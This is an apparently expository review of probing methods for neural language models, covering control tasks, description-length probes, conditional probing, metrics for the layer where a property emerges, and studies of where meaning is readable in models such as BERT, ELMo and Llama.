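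"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" trained probes to predict 45 parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers above its word embeddings. At layer 1, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points of accuracy on the real labels could easily have come from its ability to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

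Selectivity also changed which layer looked best. The untrained layer in this table has random weights and receives ELMo's embeddings.

| Linear probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| Layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has higher accuracy, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read at layer 1, and that probes use it as a shortcut to the part of speech. Layer 2 scores slightly lower on the real labels, so its higher selectivity comes entirely from its lower score on the random ones. A layer can therefore have higher selectivity just by losing a surface property.

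Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a normal part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone, since the layer has to contain information about which word is present. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity throughout training in two Pythia models, for properties such as the distance between grammatically linked words. The random labels depended only on the word, which was easy to read from the layer, while the real labels depended on context, so negative selectivity doesn't show that a property is absent.

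Testing a probe with random labels can still expose serious mistakes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used a strong probe to look for the colours of objects in six models. In every model, the probe's top ten guesses included the correct colour more than 88% of the time, but it did about as well with random labels. The task had only about eight colours, so the probe could succeed largely by learning which colours were possible.

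A control has to be designed for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested whether probes could count the letters in words they had not seen in training, so a control that gave each word a random label would be pointless because no probe could have memorised those labels.

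### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort needed to achieve a probe's accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have a layer's representations of n examples, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the labels follow a clear pattern in the representations, a probe can learn it from a few examples and predict the rest, so Alice can send the labels in fewer bits.

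In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks that end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n. The first block costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. Alice and Bob then each train the same probe on everything sent so far, and use its probabilities to encode the next block. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(y_{tᵢ+1}, …, y_{tᵢ₊₁} | x_{tᵢ+1}, …, x_{tᵢ₊₁}),

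where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and p_θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples.

Suppose there are eight labels from two equally likely classes, and the blocks end at examples 2, 4 and 8. With layer A, the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 after two examples and 0.95 after four. With layer B, it gives 0.5 and then 0.6. The costs in bits are:

| | Labels 1–2 | Labels 3–4 | Labels 5–8 | Total |
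| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer A | 2 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Layer B | 2 | 2 | 2.95 | 6.95 |

Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 8 bits. Suppose that after training on all eight examples, both probes give each correct label a probability of 0.95. The layers would then look equally good in an ordinary comparison. Encoding the labels with either final probe would take 0.59 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the rest of each layer's total as the number of bits needed to describe the model, which is 2.35 for layer A and 6.36 for layer B.

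They also used a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly and pays for their precision. The two codes gave similar results. The online results for ELMo, with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units, were:

| | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real labels | Code length, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
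| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels needed a much longer code. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at this layer was higher on the random labels in eight cases, but their code was never shorter. The random seed determined which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy, while layer 1 always had the shorter code.

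On the same model and property, selectivity favours layer 2 and description length favours layer 1. The code length for the real labels is the more direct measure of where a property is easiest to read, because it measures how easily a probe learns parts of speech from a layer. Selectivity also depends on how hard the random labels are to learn, and they became harder with depth. The gap between the code lengths for the real and random labels is likewise largest at layer 2.

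Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version in which all the weights above the embeddings were random. For semantic roles, such as who did what to whom, encoding the labels took 381 kilobits at layer 0. At layer 1 it took 365 in the random version and 212 in the trained one, so nearly all the improvement came from training. For parts of speech, the random version achieved more than half of the trained version's improvement, which suggests that mixing in neighbouring words helps a lot even without training.

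Probes measured by description length still need controls. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code to a forecasting model and adds a control task, because a good probe should shorten the code for real labels but not for random ones.

### The labels come from an observer

All these scores depend on labels that someone chose, and the labels may be easy to guess from the surface of the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with a floor, the best score possible from a stated set of simple features, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input. The useful number is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

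U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Several studies have used probes to argue that language models represent whether a statement is true. For statements such as "fifty is larger than thirty", Garg found that the wording alone predicted the answer with 97 to 99% accuracy, so a high probe score is very weak evidence that the model represents truth. The evidence was far stronger when the probe was trained on statements about numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, where the probe was right 97% of the time and the wording alone 49%.

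How an observer describes a property can matter as much as the choice of property. Othello-GPT is a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello, in which discs change colour during play. A linear probe that labelled each square black, white or empty reached 74%. Garg's floor, which used who placed each disc but ignored later colour changes, reached 80%. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, a linear probe reached 99% against a floor of 81%.

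The two sets of labels describe the same board. A disc is black if either it belongs to the player about to move or that player is White, but not both. This is an exclusive or, which a linear reader can't compute even when it has both facts. A researcher who tried only the black and white labels could have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) defines epiplexity, a measure for limited readers that needs no labels. Epiplexity is the information in the model that describes a dataset most briefly within a fixed computing budget. A rough estimate is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss, much like the model's share of the code length in Voita and Titov's online code. Random noise scores low because there is nothing to learn from it. Finzi and colleagues use epiplexity to compare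 training data. It counts any structure that a model can learn, whether or not it is relevant to a particular task, so applied to a layer, it would not distinguish patterns in spelling from patterns in meaning.

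## What it means for a property to first appear at a layer

A probe trained on the same labels at every layer gives a curve of scores against depth. Researchers often reduce this curve to one number, the layer where the property is, but they do so in different ways. The accuracies in this table are invented, for a network with five layers above its embeddings:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
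| Accuracy (%) | 60 | 78 | 84 | 86 | 87 | 85 |
| Gain over layer 0 (points) | 0 | 18 | 24 | 26 | 27 | 25 |
| Gain over the layer before (points) | | 18 | 6 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

The peak, or the layer with the highest accuracy, is layer 4. The centre of mass is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's gain g over layer 0:

Σ ℓ·g_ℓ / Σ g_ℓ = (1×18 + 2×24 + 3×26 + 4×27 + 5×25) / 120 ≈ 3.1.

A threshold of 90% of the peak gain is 24.3 points. Layer 2 falls just short of it, so layer 3 is the first to pass. The largest local gain (the rise from one layer to the next) is at layer 1.

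The peak is useful to someone who wants to read the property as accurately as possible. But layers 2 to 5 are within three points of one another, so a little noise could move the peak by several layers.

The centre of mass uses the whole curve, which makes it steadier, but it also depends on how long the property stays readable. Adding five more layers at 85% would move it from 3.1 to 5.6 and leave the other three readings unchanged. Some researchers weight by accuracy instead of the gain, as in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026). That gives about 2.7 here, close to the 2.5 that a flat curve would give, so it barely reflects the rise.

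Of the four, the largest local gain best identifies where the network makes the property readable. It does not show whether the property is readable enough at that layer to be useful, and in this example a third of the total gain comes after layer 1.

In real models, the choice of reading can reverse the order in which two properties appear. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, gave six language models maths questions, each with one possible answer. They probed for whether the answer was correct and, if it was wrong, for which of 23 misconceptions lay behind it. They defined the emergence layer as the first layer where

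score ≥ chance + 0.8 × (peak − chance).

By this definition, misconceptions emerged before correctness in all six models, with misconceptions at relative depths of 0.28 to 0.53 and correctness at 0.57 to 0.96. Using 0.9 instead of 0.8 in the definition reversed the order in two models, because their misconception scores kept rising until the last layers. However, misconception scores peaked after correctness scores in four models, at the same layer in one, and earlier in only one. Correctness scores also peaked at only 0.58 to 0.71, where chance was 0.5, so their emergence layers depend on a small rise.

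Kavuri and colleagues measure the rise from chance, whereas the 90% threshold in the invented example is based on the rise from layer 0. If chance were 50% in that example, 90% of the way from chance to the peak would be 83.3%, and the first layer to pass would be layer 2 instead of layer 3.

### Distinguishing a first appearance from noise

Another kind of threshold marks the score a probe could reach by chance. A researcher shuffles the labels, retrains the probes many times and sets the threshold above nearly all the resulting scores. The onset is the first layer where the score with the true labels exceeds the threshold and stays above it for several layers in a row.

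*One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on artificial data with 65 stages of depth and a weak signal that began at stage 20. Requiring three stages in a row put the onset at stage 1 when the noise at neighbouring stages was strongly correlated, but only two stages late when the noise was independent. Transformers resemble the correlated case, because their residual connections tend to carry a score that is high by chance into the next layer.

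Requiring the property to appear at five stages in a row put the onset at exactly stage 20. But resampling the data gave an uncertainty interval 22 stages wide, so an onset reported without an interval can look far more precise than it is.

They then studied Boltz-1, a model that predicts how proteins and the molecules that bind to them fit together. Their probes predicted which parts of a protein line the pocket where a molecule binds. With shuffled labels, the three-layer rule gave a false onset in 12 to 17% of cases and the five-layer rule in 4 to 7%, close to the intended 5%. With real labels, the score was above the threshold at all 48 layers in all four groups of proteins, so the onset did not differ between the groups. The first layer to reach 90% of the available gain did differ, and was latest for proteins from familiar families with unfamiliar pockets.

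Beating chance is also a low standard, because a probe can do it using only surface properties of the text. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes at their onset layers with a predictor that used only weighted word counts from the prompt. In 12 of 24 cases, including 9 of the 11 that involved recalling facts, the probe did no better than the word counts. For one set of factual questions in Qwen2.5-3B, the onset was layer 5 of 36, where the probe's AUROC was 0.654, compared with 0.670 for the word counts. The probe reached 0.784 at a later layer. For a researcher interested in meaning, the first layer where the probe beats the word counts is a better candidate for the onset than the first where it beats chance.

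### The BERT pipeline and its critics

Older language software often analysed parts of speech first, then grammar, then meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that BERT's layers follow the same order. The study used eight labelling tasks and two measures of depth on a 24-layer version of BERT.

For one measure, a single probe reads a weighted sum of all the layers:

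h = γ Σ s_ℓ h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is a token's vector at layer ℓ, γ is a scaling factor and the mixing weights s_ℓ add up to 1. Training sets the weights along with the rest of the probe. The average layer number under these weights, Σ ℓ·s_ℓ, is the centre of gravity.

The other measure uses a series of cumulative probes. The probe P_ℓ can draw on layer ℓ and every layer before it, so adding layer ℓ changes the score by

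Δ_ℓ = Score(P_ℓ) − Score(P_ℓ₋₁).

The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these changes, Σ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ, starting from layer 1. If cumulative probes on the invented network scored 60, 78, 84, 86, 87 and 87, its expected layer would be 40/27, or about 1.5. This is much earlier than the centre of mass of 3.1, because the expected layer counts each gain only once, at the layer where it occurs.

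Tenney and colleagues found that parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread across nearly the whole network.

The two measures gave different depths. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to shortcuts, since simple statistics are enough to guess many labels. At layer 0, probes could already identify 89% of parts of speech.

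The order also held only on average. In a sentence that began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying Toronto as the thing being "smoked".

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, reanalysed these results. The expected layer correlated with the pipeline order at 0.93, but the centre of gravity correlated at only 0.32, which could easily be chance with eight tasks. The largest local gain came within the first four layers for every task, and at layer 1 for six of the eight, so locating tasks by this gain would show hardly any pipeline.

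Niu and colleagues also call the expected layer a statistical fallacy. They argue that layer numbers give only an order, and that averaging them treats the steps between layers as equal. This objection seems too strong, because layer numbers count steps of computation, so their average has a meaning. However, the step from layer 1 to 2 may change the representation much more than the step from 20 to 21.

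Their own experiment on ten other tasks is stronger evidence against the pipeline claim. They trained each probe with 20 random seeds and compared the layer depth it relied on most with the expected order of surface, then grammar, then meaning. The rank correlation was 0.50, but only 0.13 without the surface tasks. BERT's layers therefore separated surface properties from the rest, but barely separated grammar from meaning.

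A property's expected layer also depends on the choice of examples. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, grouped examples by context length, the distance between the first and last token that a prediction concerns. Longer contexts tended to have higher expected layers. Within every range of lengths, grammatical links had a lower expected layer than named entities such as people and places. But the order reversed if all the grammatical links spanned at least nine tokens and all the named entities spanned three to five. By varying the mix of lengths, a researcher could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks.

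*Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) used the expected layer to compare different parts of the same sentence's structure in BERT. Links within phrases, such as those inside the subject, had lower expected layers than links between the main verb and its direct dependents. Comparing parts of the same sentences removes some differences between datasets, but links to the verb can span more words, so context length may still contribute to the gap.

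### Subtracting what the embedding already held

Many words have the same part of speech in nearly every context, so a probe can often identify it from the embedding alone. Suppose a deeper layer encodes only what the embedding doesn't determine, such as whether "run" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. An ordinary probe would score lower there than at layer 0, even though the layer has added the information that requires context.

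Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this problem by giving the probe both the layer and the embedding. If B is the embedding and R is the layer's representation, the score is

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is the probe's performance, the square brackets join two vectors end to end and 0 is a vector of zeros. When performance is the negative of the probe's average loss in bits, this estimates conditional usable information:

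I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, R).

In the two-bit network, a logistic reader can extract 1 bit about a at layer 0 and 0.5 bits at layer 1. Subtracting the layer 0 score from the layer 1 score gives −0.5, as if the hidden layer had negative information about a. The conditional score is 0, because the hidden layer adds nothing about a to what layer 0 provides. Both methods give a score of 1 bit for whether the two bits differ.

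Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo, the model for which selectivity and description length favoured different layers. The gains are in bits:

| | Layer 1, ordinary | Layer 2, ordinary | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
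| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Layer 1 still has more information about parts of speech, but the conditional method halves its lead. In theory, a conditional score cannot be lower than an ordinary one, since the probe could ignore the embedding. The drop from 0.18 to 0.17 for sentiment must therefore come from imperfect estimation, and differences of 0.01 in this table mean little.

They also tested RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT. Ordinary probes showed part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. Conditional probes showed that only the part already available in the embedding declined, while the part that depended on context persisted into much deeper layers. Conditioning on the embedding did not change the pattern for named entities and sentiment, the properties closest to meaning.

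### Gains from one layer to the next

A conditional score at layer 8 still includes everything that layers 1 to 7 added. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore compare each layer with the one just before it. If Acc(i) is a probe's accuracy at layer i, their four basic metrics are:

| | Ordinary | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
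| Global, compared with layer 0 | Acc(i) − Acc(0) | Acc([i; 0]) − Acc(0) |
| Local, compared with the layer before | Acc(i) − Acc(i−1) | Acc([i; i−1]) − Acc(i−1) |

They also express each layer's conditional local gain, LCP, as a share of all such gains in the network and count any loss as zero:

EMI_i = max(0, LCP_i) / Σ_k max(0, LCP_k).

They tested seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language, on two pairs of tasks. One pair was to identify parts of speech when a word had its most frequent tag and when it had another tag. The other pair was to find a word's grammatical parent (the word it depends on) and its grandparent (the parent's parent). They expected less frequent tags to appear later than the most frequent ones, and grandparents later than parents. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

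| | Most frequent tag | Other tags | Parent | Grandparent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer with the highest global score, ordinary | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Layer with the highest global score, conditional | 7.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Layer with the largest local gain, ordinary | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Layer with the largest local gain, conditional | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Share of gains in layers 1–3 | 76% | 77% | 67% | 61% |

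The global scores usually peak in the middle of the network, but most of the gain comes in the first three layers. Layer 1 is the first that can draw on neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the features most important for these tasks are surprisingly shallow.

The local gains mostly did not follow the expected order. The less frequent tags had their largest conditional gain earlier than the most frequent ones in four of the seven models, at the same layer in three, and later in none. One reason may be that the embedding already identifies the most frequent tag well, which leaves only small and uneven gains for the layers above. Grandparents had their largest gain later than parents in two models, earlier in two, and at the same layer in three. The shares of early gain fit the expected order for parents and grandparents on average, but not in every model.

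The results also varied widely between models. Layer 1 provided 55% of the gain for less frequent tags in the Finnish model but only 3% in the Turkish one. The models differed in training data as well as language, so the cause is unclear.

These results show that a high score in a middle layer can consist largely of gains made in much earlier layers. All the tasks concern grammar, so the results do not show where meaning appears, but a semantic property could follow the same pattern.

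### Properties that disappear or change form

Local metrics are based on the assumption that gains build on one another. In another invented example, a probe scores 60%, 80%, 65% and 80% at layers 0 to 3. The positive gains are 20 points at layer 1 and 15 at layer 3, so layer 3 gets 43% of the credit, although the probe scores no higher there than at layer 1. Kunz and Kuhlmann acknowledge that their metrics do not account for losses, and that a transformer's residual connections can carry information past a layer.

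*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Gemma-2-2B, where probe scores for reasoning fall below their layer-0 level between layers 6 and 14 and recover at layer 15. By the data-processing inequality, the information must have been present throughout the dip, in a form or at tokens that the probe could not read. The first layer to score above layer 0 could come before the dip, but if the score must also stay above that level in later layers, the property can first appear only at layer 15 or later.

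A property may also be almost as readable at the first layer as at its peak. In a video model studied in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), probes for physical plausibility reached 69.8% at layer 0, the first layer tested, and peaked at 70.1% at layer 5. This difference is far smaller than the variation between test splits, which was 3.5 points at layer 0, so there is no good evidence that anything emerged at layer 5.

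Sometimes an early probe succeeds by detecting a simpler property than the one intended. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. On simple statements without "not", they were nearly perfect from layer 4. On negated statements, the same probes from layers 4 to 10 got the answers backwards. They may have detected whether the words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do, regardless of "not". The failure disappeared in the middle layers, so the truth of the whole statement seems to become readable later than layer 4, which the test without negation could not show.

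In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) tested probes across layers to look for false early successes. They studied jealousy and two of its causes in eight language models, using pairs of short scenarios. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key and the next performer either sounds like a professional or also does badly. At each layer, they averaged the differences between the paired scenarios' vectors to get a direction, then checked whether it ranked new pairs correctly.

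Probe accuracy fluctuated in the early layers, rose in the middle and settled near 100% in the middle-to-late layers. For some factors, accuracy also peaked early, but probes trained on those early layers did badly when applied to later ones. Shou and Guan suggest that the early probes relied on surface properties such as sentence length.

A failure to transfer is weak evidence for that explanation, because a layer can change the form of information without losing it. For example, if a layer only swapped two units, a probe trained before the swap could fail after it. The high accuracy in the late layers is also less informative than it looks, because each prompt ended just before the model would answer "High" or "Low", and Shou and Guan kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly. The last layers therefore had to contain the right answer in some form.

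*Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) uses the transfer test to study changes of form. It trains one probe on layers 20 to 31 and applies it to layers 0 to 19, and it uses separate probes to measure what is readable at each layer. The separate probes could identify a Greek sentence's type from early layers onwards, but only from tokens after the clause that determines it. On tokens before that clause, they performed at chance at every layer because the model had not yet received the words that determine the type.

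## Where probes find meaning in language models

The pipeline result came from BERT, which is small by current standards. More recent studies probe models with up to 32 billion parameters, and some test for properties closer to meaning than parts of speech are, such as how pleasant a word is or how the people in a story are related. Their results differ on the depth at which meaning is easiest to decode.

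### What people associate with a word

Psychologists have collected ratings and reaction times for thousands of English words. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) used 58 word features, mostly from such data. They include valence (how positive or negative a word is), concreteness, how strongly a word evokes a taste or a movement, and the age at which people learn it. A few, such as how often a word occurs, come from collections of text. The paper probed five encoders with 304 to 570 million parameters and five decoders with 14 to 32 billion.

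A word has a different vector in every context, so they extracted its vectors in three ways:

- isolated, with the word as the only input
- template, with the word in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?"
- averaged, with the mean of the word's vectors in 50 sentences from the web.

At each layer, a linear probe learned to predict a feature from the vectors of some words and was then tested on others, so it could not succeed by memorising individual words.

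Context made every feature easier to read. The median gain in selectivity over isolated words was 0.112, on a scale based on R². Averaged vectors did best, but the template also beat isolated words. That is more surprising, because the template is the same for every word and so adds no information about any of them. It must change how the model processes the word so that a linear probe can extract the features more easily.

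The extraction method also changed where the features seemed to be. Selectivity peaked later and more sharply for isolated words than for words in context, where large parts of the network reached 80 to 90% of the peak. The differences between methods were about as large as the differences between models.

The order of the features was more stable. With averaged vectors, word frequency had an early centre of mass, while valence, concreteness and social meaning had later ones. The rank correlation between any two models' orders was above 0.30, and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. The order persisted when Tikhomirova and Wulff left out frequency and the other features that come from text collections. But the curves are so flat that a later centre of mass does not mean a feature is absent from the early layers. Many of the features also overlap, since people tend to learn common words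 young and recognise them quickly.

The final layer never had the highest selectivity for any feature in any model. This result depends partly on the control task, which shuffled the feature values among the words. The probe's R² on that task ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. Selectivity subtracts this score, and subtracting a negative number raises the result, so a layer can gain selectivity because its probe overfits the shuffled values. For example, a layer with an R² of 0.60 on real values and −0.10 on shuffled ones has a selectivity of 0.70. A layer with scores of 0.65 and −0.01 predicts the feature better, but its selectivity is only 0.66.

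The choice of measure mattered for encoders, where the best layer was in the last fifth of the layers in 7% of cases by selectivity and 30% by plain R². For decoders, this happened in less than 1% of cases by either measure, so the evidence that late layers are worse is much stronger for them. But the loss was moderate even in decoders, where R² in the last fifth of the layers averaged 0.05 below its peak.

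### How long a word's identity stays readable

A probe for valence succeeds if a layer encodes which word it has received in a form that places similar words together, so it is useful to know how deep in the network a word's identity remains readable. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, to predict the lemma and inflection of words in sentences from six languages. A lemma is a word's base form, which is the same for "walk" and "walked". Inflection is a word's grammatical form, such as past tense, which is the same for "walked" and "jumped".

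Linear probes identified the lemma with 80 to 100% accuracy in the first layers and were less accurate in deeper ones. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 30% in DeBERTa-v3-Large and from 95% to 25% in the Turkish models, but was still 60 to 80% in the final layers of the Russian models. Accuracy for inflection was 90 to 100% at every layer in most languages.

Residual connections keep a word's embedding in its vector at every later layer, unless later layers cancel it or add so much that a probe can no longer pick it out. This helps explain why word identity fades slowly. Li and Subramani also probed the output of the attention heads, the components that bring in information from other tokens. In the middle layers, the lemma was much harder to read from this output than from the full vector.

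Li and Subramani interpreted the decline as a change of form, with lemmas encoded increasingly nonlinearly, but their evidence conflicts. In one place they report that small neural networks identified lemmas better than linear probes in every language, and in another that linear probes were 0.2 to 0.5 more accurate across languages. The neural networks also had only 64 hidden units to distinguish thousands of lemmas, so they could have failed even where the information was available. The abstract of the 2026 version describes lexical identity as weakening with depth and does not mention a nonlinear form.

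Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages and close to zero for lemmas. Li and Subramani conclude that models memorise lemmas and learn general rules for inflection, but the control task does not support the claim about lemmas. A lemma is close to an arbitrary label for a word, like the labels in the control task. A probe that can identify the word will do well on both tasks, so selectivity would be near zero however the model stores lemmas.

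Both properties concern the form of individual words, so the study does not test whether current models follow the order that Tenney and colleagues reported for BERT, in which parts of speech come before semantic roles and coreference.

### Relations described in a text

Ratings of single words leave out much of what a text means. "The dog is to the left of the cat" and "the cat is to the left of the dog" contain the same words but describe different scenes. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a layer encodes such relations, using short descriptions of five kinds of structure: the order of mathematical variables, the layout of objects, family trees, metro maps, and people who follow or help one another.

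Their probe is a matrix B that maps the vectors of two entities, h_i and h_j, into a smaller space. The difference between the mapped vectors is

δ_ij = B(h_i − h_j).

The length of δ_ij should match the number of steps between the entities in the structure, and its direction should show the type of relation. If the text states that x is less than y and y is less than z, a perfect probe could place x, y and z at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Distances would then match the number of steps, and "greater than" would always point the same way. No flat space can represent every family tree or metro map exactly, so the probe can only approximate them.

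A separate probe was trained for each layer and each kind of structure, using 30 structures described in 20 ways each, and tested on 50 new structures. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the scores peaked around layers 12 to 15, at a relative depth of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The rank correlation between the probe's distances and the true ones was about 0.80, and the correlation for relation types was between 0.50 and 0.70. Both scores declined after the peak but stayed fairly high.

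Diego-Simón and colleagues controlled for surface properties in several ways. They randomised the order of the sentences and switched between equivalent wordings, such as "James is the dad of Joseph" and "Joseph is the son of James". They also listed all the entities at the end in a fixed order and probed only that list, so that the distance between words in the description would not reveal the answer. The same model with random weights scored close to zero at every layer, which is strong evidence that the probe depends on something the model learned.

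In tests with new vocabulary, replacing the relation words, for example "left of" with "leftward of", lowered the scores only modestly. Replacing the entity names lowered them much more, although the scores stayed well above the random baseline. Part of what the probe learned was therefore specific to the names in its training data. In family trees, the probe could already read relation types fairly well from shallow layers, probably because a name like "James" rules out "mother", so high scores in those layers are weak evidence that the model has worked out how the family members are related.

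The distance scores could also be explained by which names occur together. Every sentence in the descriptions states a relation, so two entities appear in the same sentence only if they are directly related. The probe could therefore recover most of the distances from a layer that encodes these co-occurrences but not what the sentences mean. Co-occurrence does not indicate which object is on the left, so the scores for relation type are better evidence of meaning.

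Diego-Simón and colleagues asked Llama questions such as which variable is immediately greater than y. Llama tended to give the correct answer a lower score when the probe made larger errors about relation type. The probe's errors about distance did not correlate with that score.

They also intervened on the model. They translated the direction for a relation, p_r, back into the model's own space and added it to the vector of the correct answer's token:

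h ← h + αs B⁺p_r,

where B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B, α sets the strength, and s is +1 or −1. In the middle layers, adding the direction raised the probability of the correct answer and subtracting it lowered that probability. Simply disturbing the model would be unlikely to produce effects with opposite signs, so later layers probably respond to something along this direction. But the comparison covered only these two conditions, without a random direction of the same size. They also changed only the vector of the correct answer. A stronger test would push a wrong entity's vector along the direction and see whether the model then chose that entity.

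### What an untrained network can do

The near-zero score of the untrained model is unusual, because random networks often do quite well on probing tasks. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small decoders from scratch and tested whether their layers encode who did what to whom. Given a sentence and a question such as "Who took a walk?", a linear probe had to mark the words that answer it. The scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the marked words and the right ones:

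| Parameters in the transformer layers | 0.4 million | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random layers | 24.2% | 25.3% | 25.5% | 26.1% |
| Trained layers, kept fixed | 36.4% | 39.6% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| All layers retrained for the task | 44.6% | 53.3% | 63.8% | 65.8% |

Random layers reach 58 to 66% of the trained layers' score. Training on text accounts for only 18.6 percentage points of the largest model's 44.7%.

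In the first two conditions, Griffiths and Musolesi let the embeddings adapt to the task, so those scores partly reflect new learning. Without that adaptation, probes on individual layers scored between 10 and 26%, but they had only 500 training examples, so their scores are not comparable with those in the table.

### When shared words outweigh shared meaning

Many applications use a layer without training a probe. A search engine, for example, may compare two texts by the distance between their vectors. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether such distances follow meaning or wording. They used triplets of an anchor text a, a paraphrase p, and a distractor d that shares many words with the anchor but means something else. A layer succeeds on a triplet if

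distance(a, p) < min[distance(a, d), distance(p, d)].

If the distances were random, each of the three pairs would be closest equally often, so a layer would succeed on a third of the triplets. A layer whose distances mainly reflected shared words would succeed on fewer.

The experiments used versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and two embedding models, and represented each text by either its last token's vector or the mean of all its tokens' vectors. With the mean, the models' success at separating paraphrases from distractors often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. With the last token, it usually stagnated or improved only slowly over the same layers. In both cases, the models became more reliable only in the later layers.

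Training a model for semantic similarity helped with only some kinds of distractor. Both embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor replaced a name, but they performed poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who acts on whom.

Rizwan and colleagues also tested each layer on MTEB, a collection of tests for text embeddings. Classification, retrieval and similarity scores dipped roughly 40 to 60 percent of the way through the network. Reranking scores stayed almost constant, and clustering generally improved with depth. The best layers were usually among the last few, though not always the last.

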